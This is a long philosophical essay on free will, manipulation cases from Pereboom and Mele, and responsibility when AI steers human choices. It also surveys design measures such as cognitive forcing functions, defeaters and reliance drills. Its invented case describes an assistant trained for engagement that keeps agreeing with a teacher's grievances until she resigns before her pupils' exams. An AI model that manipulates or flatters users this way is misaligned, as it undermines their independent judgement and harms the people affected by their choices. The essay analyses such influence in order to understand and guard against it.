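The evidence comes from experiments that Benjamin Libet ran in the 1980s. Shum, Galang and Brass (2025), in *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, describe the usual method. Participants watch a dot move around a clock face, press a key whenever they like, and then report where the dot was when they decided to press. Meanwhile, scalp electrodes record the readiness potential, a slow change in electrical activity before a voluntary movement. According to Libet's figures, quoted in *Free Will as a Paradox*, this change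 began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but people reported an intention to move only about 200 milliseconds before it. Libet thought that people could still veto the movement in the remaining time.

The early signal may not be a decision. According to *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, it may reflect random fluctuations in brain activity that build up until they cross a threshold, in which case the decision comes much later. The evidence for this is still indirect. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* reports that some recent experiments found the signal before arbitrary choices but not before more deliberate ones. Choosing when to press a key has no real consequences, so experiments that use this task may reveal little about a decision such as whether to lend a brother money.

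Dennett replies that the participants did decide consciously, when they agreed to follow the instructions, and then delegated the exact timing to some part of their brains. He compares them to a factory worker who handcuffs herself to safety levers that pull her hands away whenever the press comes down. She may have made that choice weeks ago and not thought about it since, but she still keeps her hands safe intentionally.

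He also rejects the complaint "my brain made me do it", because a person's brain is part of her. "If you make yourself really small, you can externalize virtually everything", he writes. This seems right, and it weakens any argument that applies Libet's findings directly to AI. A woman who leaves the timing of a keypress to her brain has delegated it to part of herself, but a mail program that writes her replies is not part of her.

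### When recommendations become norms

Fourneret and Yvert argue that algorithms create norms, which are standards that people come to see as normal and act on. Their argument doesn't rely on determinism or brain signals. They describe three ways this happens. First, algorithms reproduce whatever is most common in their training data, good or bad. Second, they feed people's past behaviour back to them, as shopping recommendations do. Third, when an algorithm predicts better than any expert, following it becomes the reasonable thing to do, so its efficiency sets the standard.

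Fourneret and Yvert worry about how algorithms affect what they call subjectivation, the process through which someone becomes aware of herself as free and responsible for her actions. She learns this from experience, which now includes using algorithms. They can help, since a search engine gives her a great deal of material to think with. But deciding means acting in doubt and risking mistakes, and people who always let a better predictor decide stop learning from their errors. Fourneret and Yvert fear that algorithms will then prescribe what people do, at the expense of their moral autonomy.

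Their 2019 version has "free will" in its title, but the argument is mostly about something else. In their example, a judge hesitates to overrule an algorithm. Philosophers disagree about whether a man who hands his wallet to an armed robber could have refused, since he controls his arm but no sensible person would risk death for a wallet. The judge's position is much less extreme, because she risks only criticism and perhaps her career. She still has enough control to be responsible for her ruling, but the algorithm gives her a reason to stop using that control, and over the years she may use it less and less.

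### Having free will and using it less

A woman who lets an assistant make 90 of her 100 decisions this month still has the ability to make them herself, just as someone who hasn't spoken all morning can still speak. She used her free will when she set up the assistant, and she uses it for the other ten decisions.

But using her free will less may eventually affect how much of it she has. Mele and O'Connor suggest that freedom comes in degrees and grows over a lifetime, as a person's past choices increasingly shape her character. If they are right, someone who delegates most of her choices at 20 will have done less to shape the person she is at 40. Kane's view has a similar consequence, because it implies that she can be responsible for acting from her character only if she made some of the hard choices that formed it. Letting an assistant decide whether she forgives her brother may therefore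 reduce her role in shaping her character much more than letting it pick her lunch.

Dennett, who thinks of free will as a competence people acquire as they grow up, told Publishers Weekly (2003) that humanity could lose it: "Freedom evolves, and that means it could go extinct." He wasn't talking about AI, but on his view the danger would come from people no longer learning to weigh reasons and answer for what they do. An AI system could contribute to that without predicting or forcing any of their choices.

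## Manipulation, free will and responsibility for a steered choice

Every choice has causes outside the chooser's control, but people react differently when one of those causes is somebody else's plan. Philosophers of free will build arguments on this reaction. They describe a person whose decision someone else has secretly arranged, expect the reader to agree that the person isn't responsible for it, and then ask how that person differs from anyone else in a deterministic world.

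Frankfurt's example of Black and Jones helped make manipulation cases important, because after it many philosophers stopped asking whether a person could have done otherwise and began asking whether she is the source of her act in the right way. McKenna's view in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* is that for these philosophers, the debate between compatibilists and incompatibilists (who hold that determinism rules out free will) now largely comes down to manipulation. The cases also fit AI fairly well, because in them one party changes how another reasons and leaves her feeling that she decided for herself. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) raise the worry that nudges could become outright pushes as people gain more control over each other's behaviour.

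### Pereboom's four cases

Derk Pereboom's argument is about what philosophers call basic desert. A person is responsible in this sense if she deserves blame just because she knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming her does any good. Sceptics such as Pereboom think nobody is responsible in this sense. *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, connects this kind of responsibility with resentment, indignation and retributive punishment.

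In all four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons. He also passes the tests that leading compatibilists have proposed. His desire to kill her isn't irresistible, and he wants to act on it. He would have held back if his reasons had been different in certain ways, and he sometimes restrains himself for moral reasons.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to think about White. The button makes his reasoning more egoistic, and they know he will then decide to kill her. He wouldn't have done so otherwise.
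2. Neuroscientists create Plum and program him from the start to reason in an often egoistic way. They can't control him afterwards, but the program leads him to kill White.
3. Plum's family and community train him to be just as egoistic, when he is too young to resist.
4. Plum has a normal upbringing in a world where earlier causes settle everything. He turns out equally egoistic and kills White.

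Most people will excuse Plum in the case with the button. Pereboom then argues that no step from one case to the next changes anything that matters to Plum's responsibility. Programming Plum in advance only adds a delay. Strict training is a less peculiar cause than programming, but Plum has no more say in it. In the ordinary deterministic world, the causes apply to everyone. If Plum isn't responsible in the first case and no step makes him responsible, he isn't responsible in the last one either, and neither is anybody else in such a world. Pereboom thinks the best explanation for Plum's lack of responsibility is that factors beyond his control determined his decision in all four cases.

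Pereboom compares this strategy with Spinoza's remark that people think they are free because they are aware of their desires but not of what causes them. The button makes the cause easy to see.

### Mele's goddess and an overnight change of values

Alfred Mele, who takes no side on whether determinism rules out responsibility, describes a case in which nobody interferes with the agent during his life. In his zygote argument, a goddess called Diana knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and all its laws. She creates a fertilised egg that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, who will perform a certain act 30 years later. Ernie grows up, thinks it over and does it. Diana didn't override his judgement, because he didn't exist when she acted. Bernie is exactly like Ernie except that he was conceived in the usual way. If Ernie isn't responsible, and how the egg was formed makes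 no difference, then Bernie isn't responsible either.

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) retells another of Mele's cases. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a murderer who enjoys killing, but leave her memory intact. She wakes up surprised to find that she wants to kill her neighbour George, decides on reflection that the wish fits her values, and kills him that afternoon. Sally and Chuck now have similar values and can reason equally well, but many people would blame only Chuck, who worked for years at becoming wholeheartedly cruel. This suggests that responsibility depends on how someone acquired her values as well as on what they are.

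Mele also has a less violent version, which Cyr's *The Parallel Manipulation Argument* quotes in Matt King's adaptation. Beth is a philosopher who does only as much work as she must. A dean wants her to be more productive, so he has a team replace her values with those of her hardworking colleague Ann.

These cases can also be a problem for libertarians. De Marco and Cyr describe Paru, whose values someone has changed much as Sally's were. Nothing determines in advance whether Paru will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious. If she still isn't responsible when she kills one of them, an undetermined choice wasn't enough to make her responsible. We therefore don't need to settle whether determinism is true before asking whether steering by AI excuses anyone.

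### The hard-line reply

Compatibilists can accept that Plum with the button is just like an ordinary person in a deterministic world, but deny that he clearly lacks responsibility. Michael McKenna calls this the hard-line reply and defends it by running Pereboom's argument backwards, starting with the ordinary Plum, who can feel remorse or pride and resents being wronged. Someone who hasn't made up her mind about free will shouldn't assume that this Plum isn't responsible, because that is what the argument is meant to prove. Since Pereboom says that no difference between the cases affects responsibility, she should also leave the question open for Plum with the button. McKenna concludes only that it isn't clear that Plum with the button lacks responsibility.

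Pereboom answers that an open-minded person should let a clear case settle an unclear one. McKenna grants that the button case should make such a person somewhat more inclined towards incompatibilism, but he thinks examples from real life count against it. He describes a woman who, as a child, watched a parent die slowly during early, brutal chemotherapy and learned from it to live life to the full. Most people would hold her responsible for how she lives, even though she didn't choose that lesson. Pereboom accepts that such cases count against his view.

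An unwelcome consequence of the hard-line reply is that Plum may deserve blame for a murder that someone else caused by pressing a button. Frankfurt's version is harsher. He holds that how freely someone acts doesn't depend on the source of the conditions that lead her to choose, so a company could rewrite a person's values overnight and she would still be fully to blame for acting on them. Some hard-liners, such as Montminy and Tinney (cited by De Marco and Cyr), argue that Plum is less blameworthy because doing the right thing is harder for him than for most people.

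### The soft-line reply

Other compatibilists agree that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists alter his deliberation with a button, but deny that ordinary people are like him. In *Taking Responsibility*, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) hold that a person is responsible for an act only if it comes from a mechanism that is her own and moderately responsive to reasons, such as ordinary deliberation. The mechanism becomes her own through her history, as she learns to see herself as someone whose choices have effects and whom others can fairly praise or blame for them. Most people take responsibility for their ordinary deliberation in this way as they grow up, but Plum never did so for deliberation that neuroscientists alter.

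Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, replies that outside influences change people's reasoning all the time. A bad smell makes people judge others more harshly, and some behave badly after hearing that their team lost, yet we still treat their reasoning as their own. In his example, neuroscientists press a button that makes Plum more egoistic, and its effect is similarly modest. Suppose it takes 15 units of extra egoism to make Plum decide to kill White, and the neuroscientists supply exactly 15. If Plum had just heard about a pay rise, it would have taken 16, and he would have spared her. He therefore still responds to reasons and has no irresistible impulse to kill, but the neuroscientists had worked out that 15 units would be enough that day.

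Soft-line replies are vulnerable because an opponent can usually rewrite the story so that the victim meets whatever condition a compatibilist proposes. McKenna therefore advises compatibilists not to rely on soft-line replies when a case comes close to meeting their conditions.

Soft-liners also disagree about which difference matters. Some say it is that the victim's new values bypassed her ability to assess them, and others say it is that she was subject to another agent's will. De Marco and Cyr test these answers with the case of Natalie, who starts out as kind as Sally was. An electromagnetic storm over her house then changes her in the same way the psychologists changed Sally.

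| Person | Cause | Excuse if bypassing matters | Excuse if another agent's will matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally | Psychologists replace her values | Yes | Yes |
| Natalie | A storm replaces her values | Yes | No |
| Ernie | A goddess designs him before birth | No | Yes |

Anyone who wants to excuse all three needs both explanations, or a better one.

### A constructed case: leaving a job

In an invented case, a chemistry teacher named Nadia talks to an AI assistant most evenings. Its developer trains it to keep people talking. With Nadia, conversations last longest when the assistant asks about her grievances and agrees with them, so it does this more and more. Nobody at the company planned this or knows about it. In January she finds her job tiring but worthwhile. By autumn she thinks the head teacher is a bully and the school is wasting her talent. In December she resigns without notice,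 three weeks before her pupils' exams. With an assistant that wasn't trained to prolong conversations, she would have stayed.

Nadia would have stayed if the school had offered her a lighter timetable, so she responds to reasons. She also reasons in the ordinary way, with a mind she has long treated as her own. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, she is probably responsible. But Pereboom's example of Plum shows that someone can meet such conditions even when an outside influence changes what they choose, and Nadia was under such an influence for a year.

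### Does it matter that nobody intended it?

*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) examines Robyn Repko Waller's proposal that a person deserves less blame if someone else effectively intends her act and intervenes to bring it about. On this view, Nadia is no less blameworthy, because nobody intended her to resign. But a man who eats a chocolate bar because a friend suggested it would be less blameworthy, though perhaps only very slightly.

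De Marco and Cyr also describe botched manipulations. In one, the psychologists want Sally to kill George, but she kills another neighbour. In another, they have the wrong address and operate on Sally by mistake. People who excuse Sally in the original story will probably excuse her in these cases too, even though nobody intended these murders. If so, Nadia could have an excuse without anyone having planned her resignation.

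Gideon Yaffe's account may suit AI better. He thinks manipulators reduce freedom by tracking their victims. If the victim strays from the intended path, the manipulator puts her back on it, so she has fewer lives open to her than someone shaped the same way by bad luck. Yaffe says tracking usually involves an intention but doesn't have to. Nadia's assistant tracks whether she keeps talking. If she tired of complaining about the school, it would find another subject. On this account, she has a better excuse for her evenings with the assistant than for leaving her job, which was a side effect of keeping her talking.

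A manipulator's power may matter more than their intention. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer imagines a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie specifically so that he will perform the act 30 years later. Fischer thinks their aim is irrelevant to whether Ernie is responsible. Mele points out that John and Mary lack the knowledge that lets Diana make certain Ernie performs the act. The developer of Nadia's assistant had no such power over her, and the assistant could easily have failed to change her mind.

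### A slow change with chances to object

Xiaofei Liu describes the case closest to Nadia's. A machine that nobody designed or controls sends out random radio signals, which shape Plum's character and thinking until he kills White. Liu concludes that Plum is as responsible as anyone else. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, replies that Plum's responsibility depends on what the signals did to him.

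De Marco uses a condition of Mele's that excuses people like Sally. It requires that, for years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do what she did, and that she was responsible for having those values. Something must then have bypassed her judgement and, very recently, transformed her values suddenly and radically, without her agreeing to the change or being responsible for it. The change must also have left her unable to act otherwise, or able to do so only because of values that came with it. Sally meets the whole condition, but Nadia meets little of it, since she had complained about her job before, thought about each grievance and still cared about her pupils. Nadia therefore can't be excused on the same grounds as Sally, though this doesn't prove that she is responsible, because people can have other excuses.

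A slow change gives someone many opportunities to object, but they may be worth less than they seem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Nadia has 50 weekly conversations about work, with a 2% chance in each that she stops to ask whether the assistant is being fair. If the chances are independent and stay the same, she has a 64% chance of asking at least once. But if each week of agreement makes her a tenth less likely to ask the next week, her chance over the year is only 18%. The later conversations are hardly new opportunities, because she judges each complaint by what earlier conversations led her to believe.

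Some kinds of pressure also damage the ability to object. Metz's *Unlearning Agency* describes a process, common in cults, that undermines a person's sense of self and competence to act. Several men in the Heaven's Gate cult volunteered for castration in line with their beliefs and said it was what they wanted. If such a process took years, its slowness wouldn't make the victims more responsible. Responsibility depends on whether someone could still assess the change while it was happening. Nadia could for most of the year, so her excuse is weaker than Sally's, but stronger than that of a colleague who resigned after talking only to friends who disagreed with her.

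### Does knowing about the influence restore control?

Sally's wish to kill George surprises her, so she notices at once that something has changed. Noticing the change doesn't help her, because she judges the wish by her new values and approves of it. Knowing about an influence restores control only if the person can still judge its effects independently.

Suppose Nadia reads in October that her assistant's developer trains it to prolong conversations. This may not change her opinion of the head teacher, just as warning people about a slanted writing assistant didn't stop their opinions from shifting. But unlike Sally, she has ways to check her opinion. She can ask a colleague whether the head is a bully, or stop using the assistant for a month and see how she feels about the school. If she does neither and resigns, she is more to blame than if she had never known.

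With weak influences, there may be no lost control to restore. In another of Mele's examples, Carl has promised himself not to eat snacks, and someone flashes hidden messages that give him a resistible urge for one about once a day. He gives in about 5% of the time. Mele finds it implausible that Carl's responsibility depends on whether such an urge came from the messages or arose in the normal way. If the assistant had made Nadia only slightly more irritable about work, we could likewise say that her responsibility didn't depend on the source of her irritation.

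### Blaming the user, the developer or both

*When AI shapes our choices without us noticing* warns that people may have to answer for choices that a system has subtly engineered. That would be especially unfair if blaming Nadia reduced the developer's blame, but blame doesn't have to be a fixed amount divided between them. If one person pays another to commit a murder, both can be fully to blame. De Marco and Cyr likewise see no need to assume that a manipulator's responsibility reduces the victim's.

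The assistant changed Nadia's view of her job, but it didn't hide the date of the exams or stop her from giving notice. She seems more to blame for how she left than for leaving. She may deserve a little less blame than someone who hadn't been steered, because a year of one-sided sympathy made it harder for her to consider the school's side.

The developer didn't intend the resignation, so the case against it has to be negligence, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care over a risk it should have known about. It was better placed than Nadia to see that risk. If one user in 100,000 leaves a job this way each year, no single user has much reason to expect it, but a company with 10 million users should expect about 100 cases a year, and it doesn't need to know who they will be. Researchers had shown in simulations that training for engagement can shift what users want. A company that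 had tested for such effects and acted on the results would deserve less blame than one that had never looked.

The developer might say that Nadia is an adult and made her own choice. That could be true even if the developer is in no position to say it. The philosopher Patrick Todd imagines a God who designs a deterministic world knowing that Ernie will commit a murder in it. Todd argues that this God couldn't properly blame Ernie, and thinks this is because Ernie isn't blameworthy. His critics reply that God may lack the standing to blame because of his own involvement, in which case other people could still blame Ernie. The critics' explanation fits Nadia's case better, since her pupils can reasonably complain about her even if the developer can't.

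Pereboom would say that neither Nadia nor the developer deserves blame in the basic sense. He still thinks we can tell people they ought not to do such things in future, as long as they may become able to refrain and telling them may help. On his view, the developer should change its training and Nadia should give notice next time.

### Responsibility for choosing to delegate

A man who gets so drunk that he can't control his car isn't excused when he hits someone, because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing, since responsibility for the crash runs back to an earlier choice he made while in control. Chuck's responsibility for his killings can similarly run back to his efforts to make himself cruel. Mele's condition leaves room for tracing too, since it gives no excuse to anyone who is responsible for the change in her own values. (If Pereboom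 is right, tracing won't make anyone deserve blame, because earlier causes had settled the earlier choice as well.)

Responsibility for what an AI does on someone's behalf depends heavily on tracing. The woman who switched on automatic answers didn't write the refusal her brother received and didn't know about it. If she is responsible for it, that is because of how she set up the program. She could have foreseen that it would sometimes answer a family message badly, so her brother can fairly blame her for not excluding the family. The same would be true if Nadia had told her assistant to manage her career and it had sent the resignation letter itself.

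Tracing is much less convincing when the person couldn't have foreseen the result. In an example by the philosopher Manuel Vargas, a 15-year-old called Jeff makes himself obnoxious to impress girls. Years later, rudeness comes naturally to him, and as a manager he is needlessly rude when laying off staff. Vargas argues that Jeff couldn't reasonably have foreseen this at 15, so tracing can't explain why we blame the manager. Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Jeff only had to foresee that he would treat some people badly, not that he would be rude during layoffs.

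How much responsibility we can trace to an earlier choice therefore depends on how precisely the person had to foresee the result. When Nadia signed up in January, she could have foreseen wasted evenings and some bad advice. She could perhaps also have foreseen that the assistant would "influence" her, but every book and friend does that, and it is too vague to make her responsible for leaving her pupils before an exam. A later choice may be a better basis for holding her responsible. Suppose her sister told her in August that Nadia had become bitter about the school since she started discussing it with the assistant, and Nadia laughed it off. She then had a specific warning, which she could have tested by talking to a colleague. Any responsibility she has for being so easily persuaded in December comes more from ignoring that warning than from accepting the terms of service in January.

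## Design and law meant to protect independent judgement

Nadia's sister noticed that Nadia was growing bitter, but many people use an assistant without anyone watching how it affects them. Designers can build some protection into the software, and governments can forbid certain kinds of influence. Researchers have tested few of the design measures well.

### Making people think before they accept an answer

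A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts people as they decide and makes them think. Hospitals used them before AI, for example by making doctors rule out a second diagnosis before settling on the first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

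Some participants saw the AI's advice and an explanation straight away. Others had to click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer before seeing it and then decide whether to change that answer. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient.

| Condition | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown at once | 56% | 8% |
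| Advice with a forcing function | 57% | 27% |

Forcing functions more than tripled the share of questions people answered correctly when the AI was wrong, but people still did much better on those questions without any AI. The three forcing functions worked about equally well.

Forcing didn't improve accuracy overall, so it probably cost something when the AI was right. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that people got about 72% of the other questions right when they saw the advice at once and 67% with forcing. Forcing therefore gained 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lost about 5 when it was right. If w is the share of questions the AI gets wrong, forcing raises accuracy when

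19w > 5(1 − w)

which means that w must be above about 21%. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by almost 4 points. The estimate is rough, because the loss of 5 points could be chance. Forcing may also be worthwhile with a very accurate AI if accepting a wrong answer does far more damage than rejecting a right one, as with doses of medicine.

People rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They trusted them slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them again, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues worried that forcing mainly helps people who already enjoy thinking hard. On the full task, when the AI was wrong, forcing raised those people's score from 2% to 11%, and other people's only from 3% to 6%. But both groups improved about equally at picking out the right ingredient,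 so the difference in benefit may be small.

Later results are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

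Ghosh and colleagues conclude that questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. However, the group given these questions did significantly better only than the group given "what if" questions, not better than the group given no questions. After adjustment for differences between participants, the assumptions group's odds of judging a draft correctly were 0.45 times those of the group given no questions. If people without questions were right 60% of the time, the assumptions group would be right about 40% of the time. The assumptions group came first in the raw figures, so the result depends heavily on the analysis. The questions didn't make the work feel more demanding. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although those who answered them missed the most errors, so users' opinions may be a poor guide to which design works.

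Forcing functions can clearly work, but a given version may not. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

It may help more to make checking easy. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. If a chatbot tells the woman from the loan example that she can afford to lend $2,000, a list of the bills it counted would let her spot the missing rent increase in seconds, but a longer paragraph of reasoning probably wouldn't. Some measures don't interrupt people. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026)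 reports that people relied less on a writing assistant when the researchers presented it as possibly having its own values.

### Signals that an answer may be wrong

People who use AI rarely get a sign that its output is unreliable. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that this weakens skilled competence, the ability to make informed judgements in one's own field, because part of that ability is knowing when to doubt a tool. A radiologist, for example, can see when a patient isn't holding his breath during an MRI scan, and so knows that the image will be unreliable.

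Their remedy is to build in "defeaters", pieces of information that give the user a reason not to accept an output. One kind, such as a warning that a patient is very unlike those in the training data, casts doubt on the system's reliability in that case. Another kind supports a different conclusion. For example, the American program NarxCare uses people's medication purchases to estimate whether they may be addicted to opioids. Those purchases can include painkillers for a pet, so software that pointed out prescriptions from vets would give the doctor a reason to discount a high score.

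In a hypothetical example, an AI gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. A warning appears on 60 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones. A user who checks only the answers with warnings checks 105 instead of 1,000, and more than half of the 105 are wrong. But the other 40 wrong answers carry no warning, and she may trust them more than she would if the system never gave warnings.

Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on defeaters is still lacking. The nearest test is *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), in which people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always advised them or sometimes withheld its advice. When the AI sometimes withheld advice, people who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice it did give, apparently because they had less of it to weigh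 against their own opinion. Other participants tended to accept less.

The AI withheld advice at random, so users could not tell from its silences when it was reliable. The silences still affected how readily people accepted the rest of its advice. All of that advice was sound, so the experts' greater trust probably helped them. But a company with a poor product might gain the same trust by having its AI occasionally decline to answer.

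Warnings also do little good if acting on them is too risky. Doctors who prescribe more opioids than NarxCare recommends risk losing their licences, so a doctor with good grounds to doubt a score may follow it anyway. The Belgian judge faced the same problem, which better software won't solve.

### Keeping skills in use

Pilots and doctors have to keep their skills up to date through regular training. Buijsman and colleagues recommend that people who share important tasks with AI similarly maintain their skills by regularly doing the work without it. They don't think every skill needs this. Few people need to practise mental arithmetic, for example, because calculators hardly ever fail and their serious errors are easy to notice.

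No known study has tested whether practising without AI preserves people's skills. The Polish colonoscopy study gives some reason for doubt. Its doctors still did some examinations without the software, but found fewer adenomas in them than before the software was introduced. Perhaps they did too few, or perhaps unaided work maintains a skill only if people pay attention to how well they are doing. Working unaided also takes time and reduces accuracy somewhat. In the insurance example, judging one claim in ten without AI lowered accuracy by half a percentage point.

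Hunter, Moulange and colleagues proposed a "reliance drill" in 2024 to test whether people notice an AI's mistakes, which practice without AI doesn't show. An organisation deliberately puts mistakes into some AI advice and sees whether its staff catch them, much as companies send employees fake phishing emails. The drill resembles the test for the contented delegate, whose assistant occasionally proposes something she ought to reject.

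A short drill can't measure precisely how well one person catches errors. If a doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. A hospital could get a more precise estimate for its doctors as a group by pooling their results. It would also need a reliable way to stop each planted error before it reached a patient. Staff may resent the drills, and those who know about them may be unusually alert for a few weeks. The proposal is sensible, but it did not include a trial showing that drills reduce over-reliance.

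It may be better to have an AI work separately from a person than to have the person correct its work. Buijsman and colleagues note that people do badly when their main job is to correct a machine doing the same task. In one study they cite, the quality of consultants' problem-solving fell by 23% when a language model wrote the first draft. In a Swedish breast screening study, by contrast, a radiologist and an AI system each read the scans without seeing the other's result, so the radiologist still practised her full skill on every scan. A suspicious finding by either could lead to more tests.

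Suppose each of two such readers finds 80% of cancers and wrongly suspects 5% of healthy women, and their errors are unrelated. Together they miss 4% of cancers (0.2 × 0.2) instead of 20%, but they raise a false alarm for almost 10% of healthy women instead of 5%. The method also saves less work than letting the AI read the scans alone. Its big advantage over warnings and drills is that it doesn't depend on the radiologist noticing the AI's mistakes. In *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), Buijsman and colleagues question whether better training and better estimates of uncertainty are enough for users to reflect critically, and again favour changing the AI's role.

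### Values that change unnoticed

Buijsman and colleagues also want to protect authentic value formation, the ability to develop values in one's field that are really one's own. As a minimum condition, they propose that a person must be able to become aware that her values have shifted, because otherwise she can't judge whether the new values fit who she is.

An AI can keep influencing people's decisions after they stop using it. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute, cited by Buijsman and colleagues, people classified medical images with help from a biased AI. When they no longer had the AI, they still made more errors than people who had never used it. This shows a lasting bias in judgement rather than a change in values, but values might shift in a similar way.

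Buijsman and colleagues suggest "positive friction", small obstacles that make people stop and reflect. Before the woman sends her brother a third refusal, her mail program could ask whether this is how she wants to treat him. They also suggest having the AI adapt to the user's values, so that the user doesn't gradually adapt to the AI's. They are especially concerned about people outside the West, since many leading chatbots lean towards Western values.

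They call for more research on whether friction helps people reflect. An AI that adapts to its user's values may flatter her, particularly if its developer trains it on her approval. It also has to decide whether to follow the values she has today or the ones she had before it started influencing her. If it followed current values, Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, would get an assistant that shared his new beliefs.

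### Questions instead of nudges

Koralus opposes using AI to nudge each person towards whatever suits her best, even if the company doing it means well. If everybody gets a different nudge, people have no shared experience to complain about, so it is hard to hold the company to account. A nudge also depends on its designer's picture of the world, which may go out of date. A default pension plan may be right for most employees today and still leave them less able to cope when the economy changes, because they never learned to think about pensions. And since people partly discover what they value by making decisions, an AI that frames all their decisions could shape the standards by which they judge it.

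But Koralus thinks people would be overwhelmed if they had to face everything alone, so he proposes AI that works like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has considered the main questions about a subject but doesn't push her towards the tutor's own view. He calls the aim erotetic equilibrium (from the Greek word for questioning). A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would still make it after considering any question in an appropriate range.

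In his example, a man in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. He would choose the same meal if he thought about his health and the delivery time, so his quick choice is in equilibrium. If the app shows him a large banner with the most popular dish in his area, he may order that instead because he is afraid of missing out, a reason he would drop on reflection. The banner makes a worse judgement easier to reach, even though it removes no options.

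Koralus requires only that the man's choice would stay the same if he asked himself all these questions, and that he responds to any that do come up. Some questions are also outside the appropriate range. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, needn't consider whether even better company is available at another table.

If an assistant asked the woman "Do you know why he needs the money?", she would learn that he had lost his job and would no longer refuse. The assistant would have changed her mind by giving her better reasons, and the new decision would be her own. However, questions can also mislead people. "Are you going to let him take advantage of you again?" would probably make her judgement worse. Koralus therefore requires the AI to seek the truth itself, as well as to ask questions.

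It is harder to settle who chooses the range of questions. Koralus wants it to come from communities of people seeking the truth, with each user deciding which communities to join. Bob would join one that asks who is hiding the evidence, and he could answer every question it raised without changing his beliefs. Koralus could reply that such a community isn't seeking the truth, but then someone other than Bob has to decide which communities are.

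Nobody has tested the complete design. Koralus cites experiments in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, but the AI argued against those beliefs, so the experiments are better evidence for persuasion than for questioning. *Is That Clear?* (2026) mentions research in which questions that made people reason about a chatbot's answers helped them recognise flawed claims. This supports part of the design, at least for claims that someone can check. Questioning also requires users' attention, and many would rather be given the answer when they are busy.

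### Is forced friction paternalistic?

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. An adult who asks for a quick answer can fairly complain if she has to wait 30 seconds because a designer thinks she should reflect. At 20 questions a day, she would wait about 61 hours a year. Koralus similarly argues that hardly anyone would buy a personal AI agent that showed them gruesome warnings whenever they wanted a soda, unless they could get no other kind.

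A designer might reply that every interface influences people, so a slow one is no more paternalistic than a fast one. Sunstein defends nudges similarly, arguing that some choice architecture is inevitable. Koralus objects that this stretches the word "architecture" too far, like calling the Amazon rainforest a garden because it has a layout. His objection works for customs and old cities, but it is less convincing for chatbots, because a company decided that the answer should appear at once. Sunstein's argument is therefore a good reason to examine fast designs as critically as slow ones, but not a reason to impose slow ones.

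Whether friction is paternalistic depends largely on whom it protects. A hospital that makes a radiologist record her own opinion before she sees the AI's is protecting the patient, so the rule is no more paternalistic than making a surgeon count the instruments. The same is true of such rules for judges and insurance claims assessors. Schools have long made pupils do things the slow way because the purpose is for them to learn.

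The objection is mostly right about an adult's own letters and money. Friction in those cases should be easy to switch off and appear mainly before large or irreversible decisions. Many people may want it, just as some gamblers ask their bank to block payments to casinos. A question about her brother also leaves the woman free to refuse him, so it interferes less than a default that sends or withholds money.

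### What developers and large companies say

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The constitution tells Claude to protect users' ability to reason for themselves, to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the situation is different if she has said she wants to improve. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign of manipulation.

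OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, forbids flattering users. It also forbids a model to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, including by selectively emphasising or omitting facts. The rule against steering would prohibit a chatbot from secretly arguing against basic income on its own initiative. It is less clear how the rule applies to a summary that omits the brother's lost job because the model misjudged what mattered.

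Both documents state good aims, and Anthropic's test of endorsement on reflection is close to what several philosophers mean by autonomy. But a chatbot usually can't tell what a user would endorse on reflection, and a user who is happy to delegate would say she endorses everything. The rules also don't show how the models behave, which requires tests such as HumanAgencyBench. Anthropic's models came last in it at respecting unusual values, though that was before the constitution was published.

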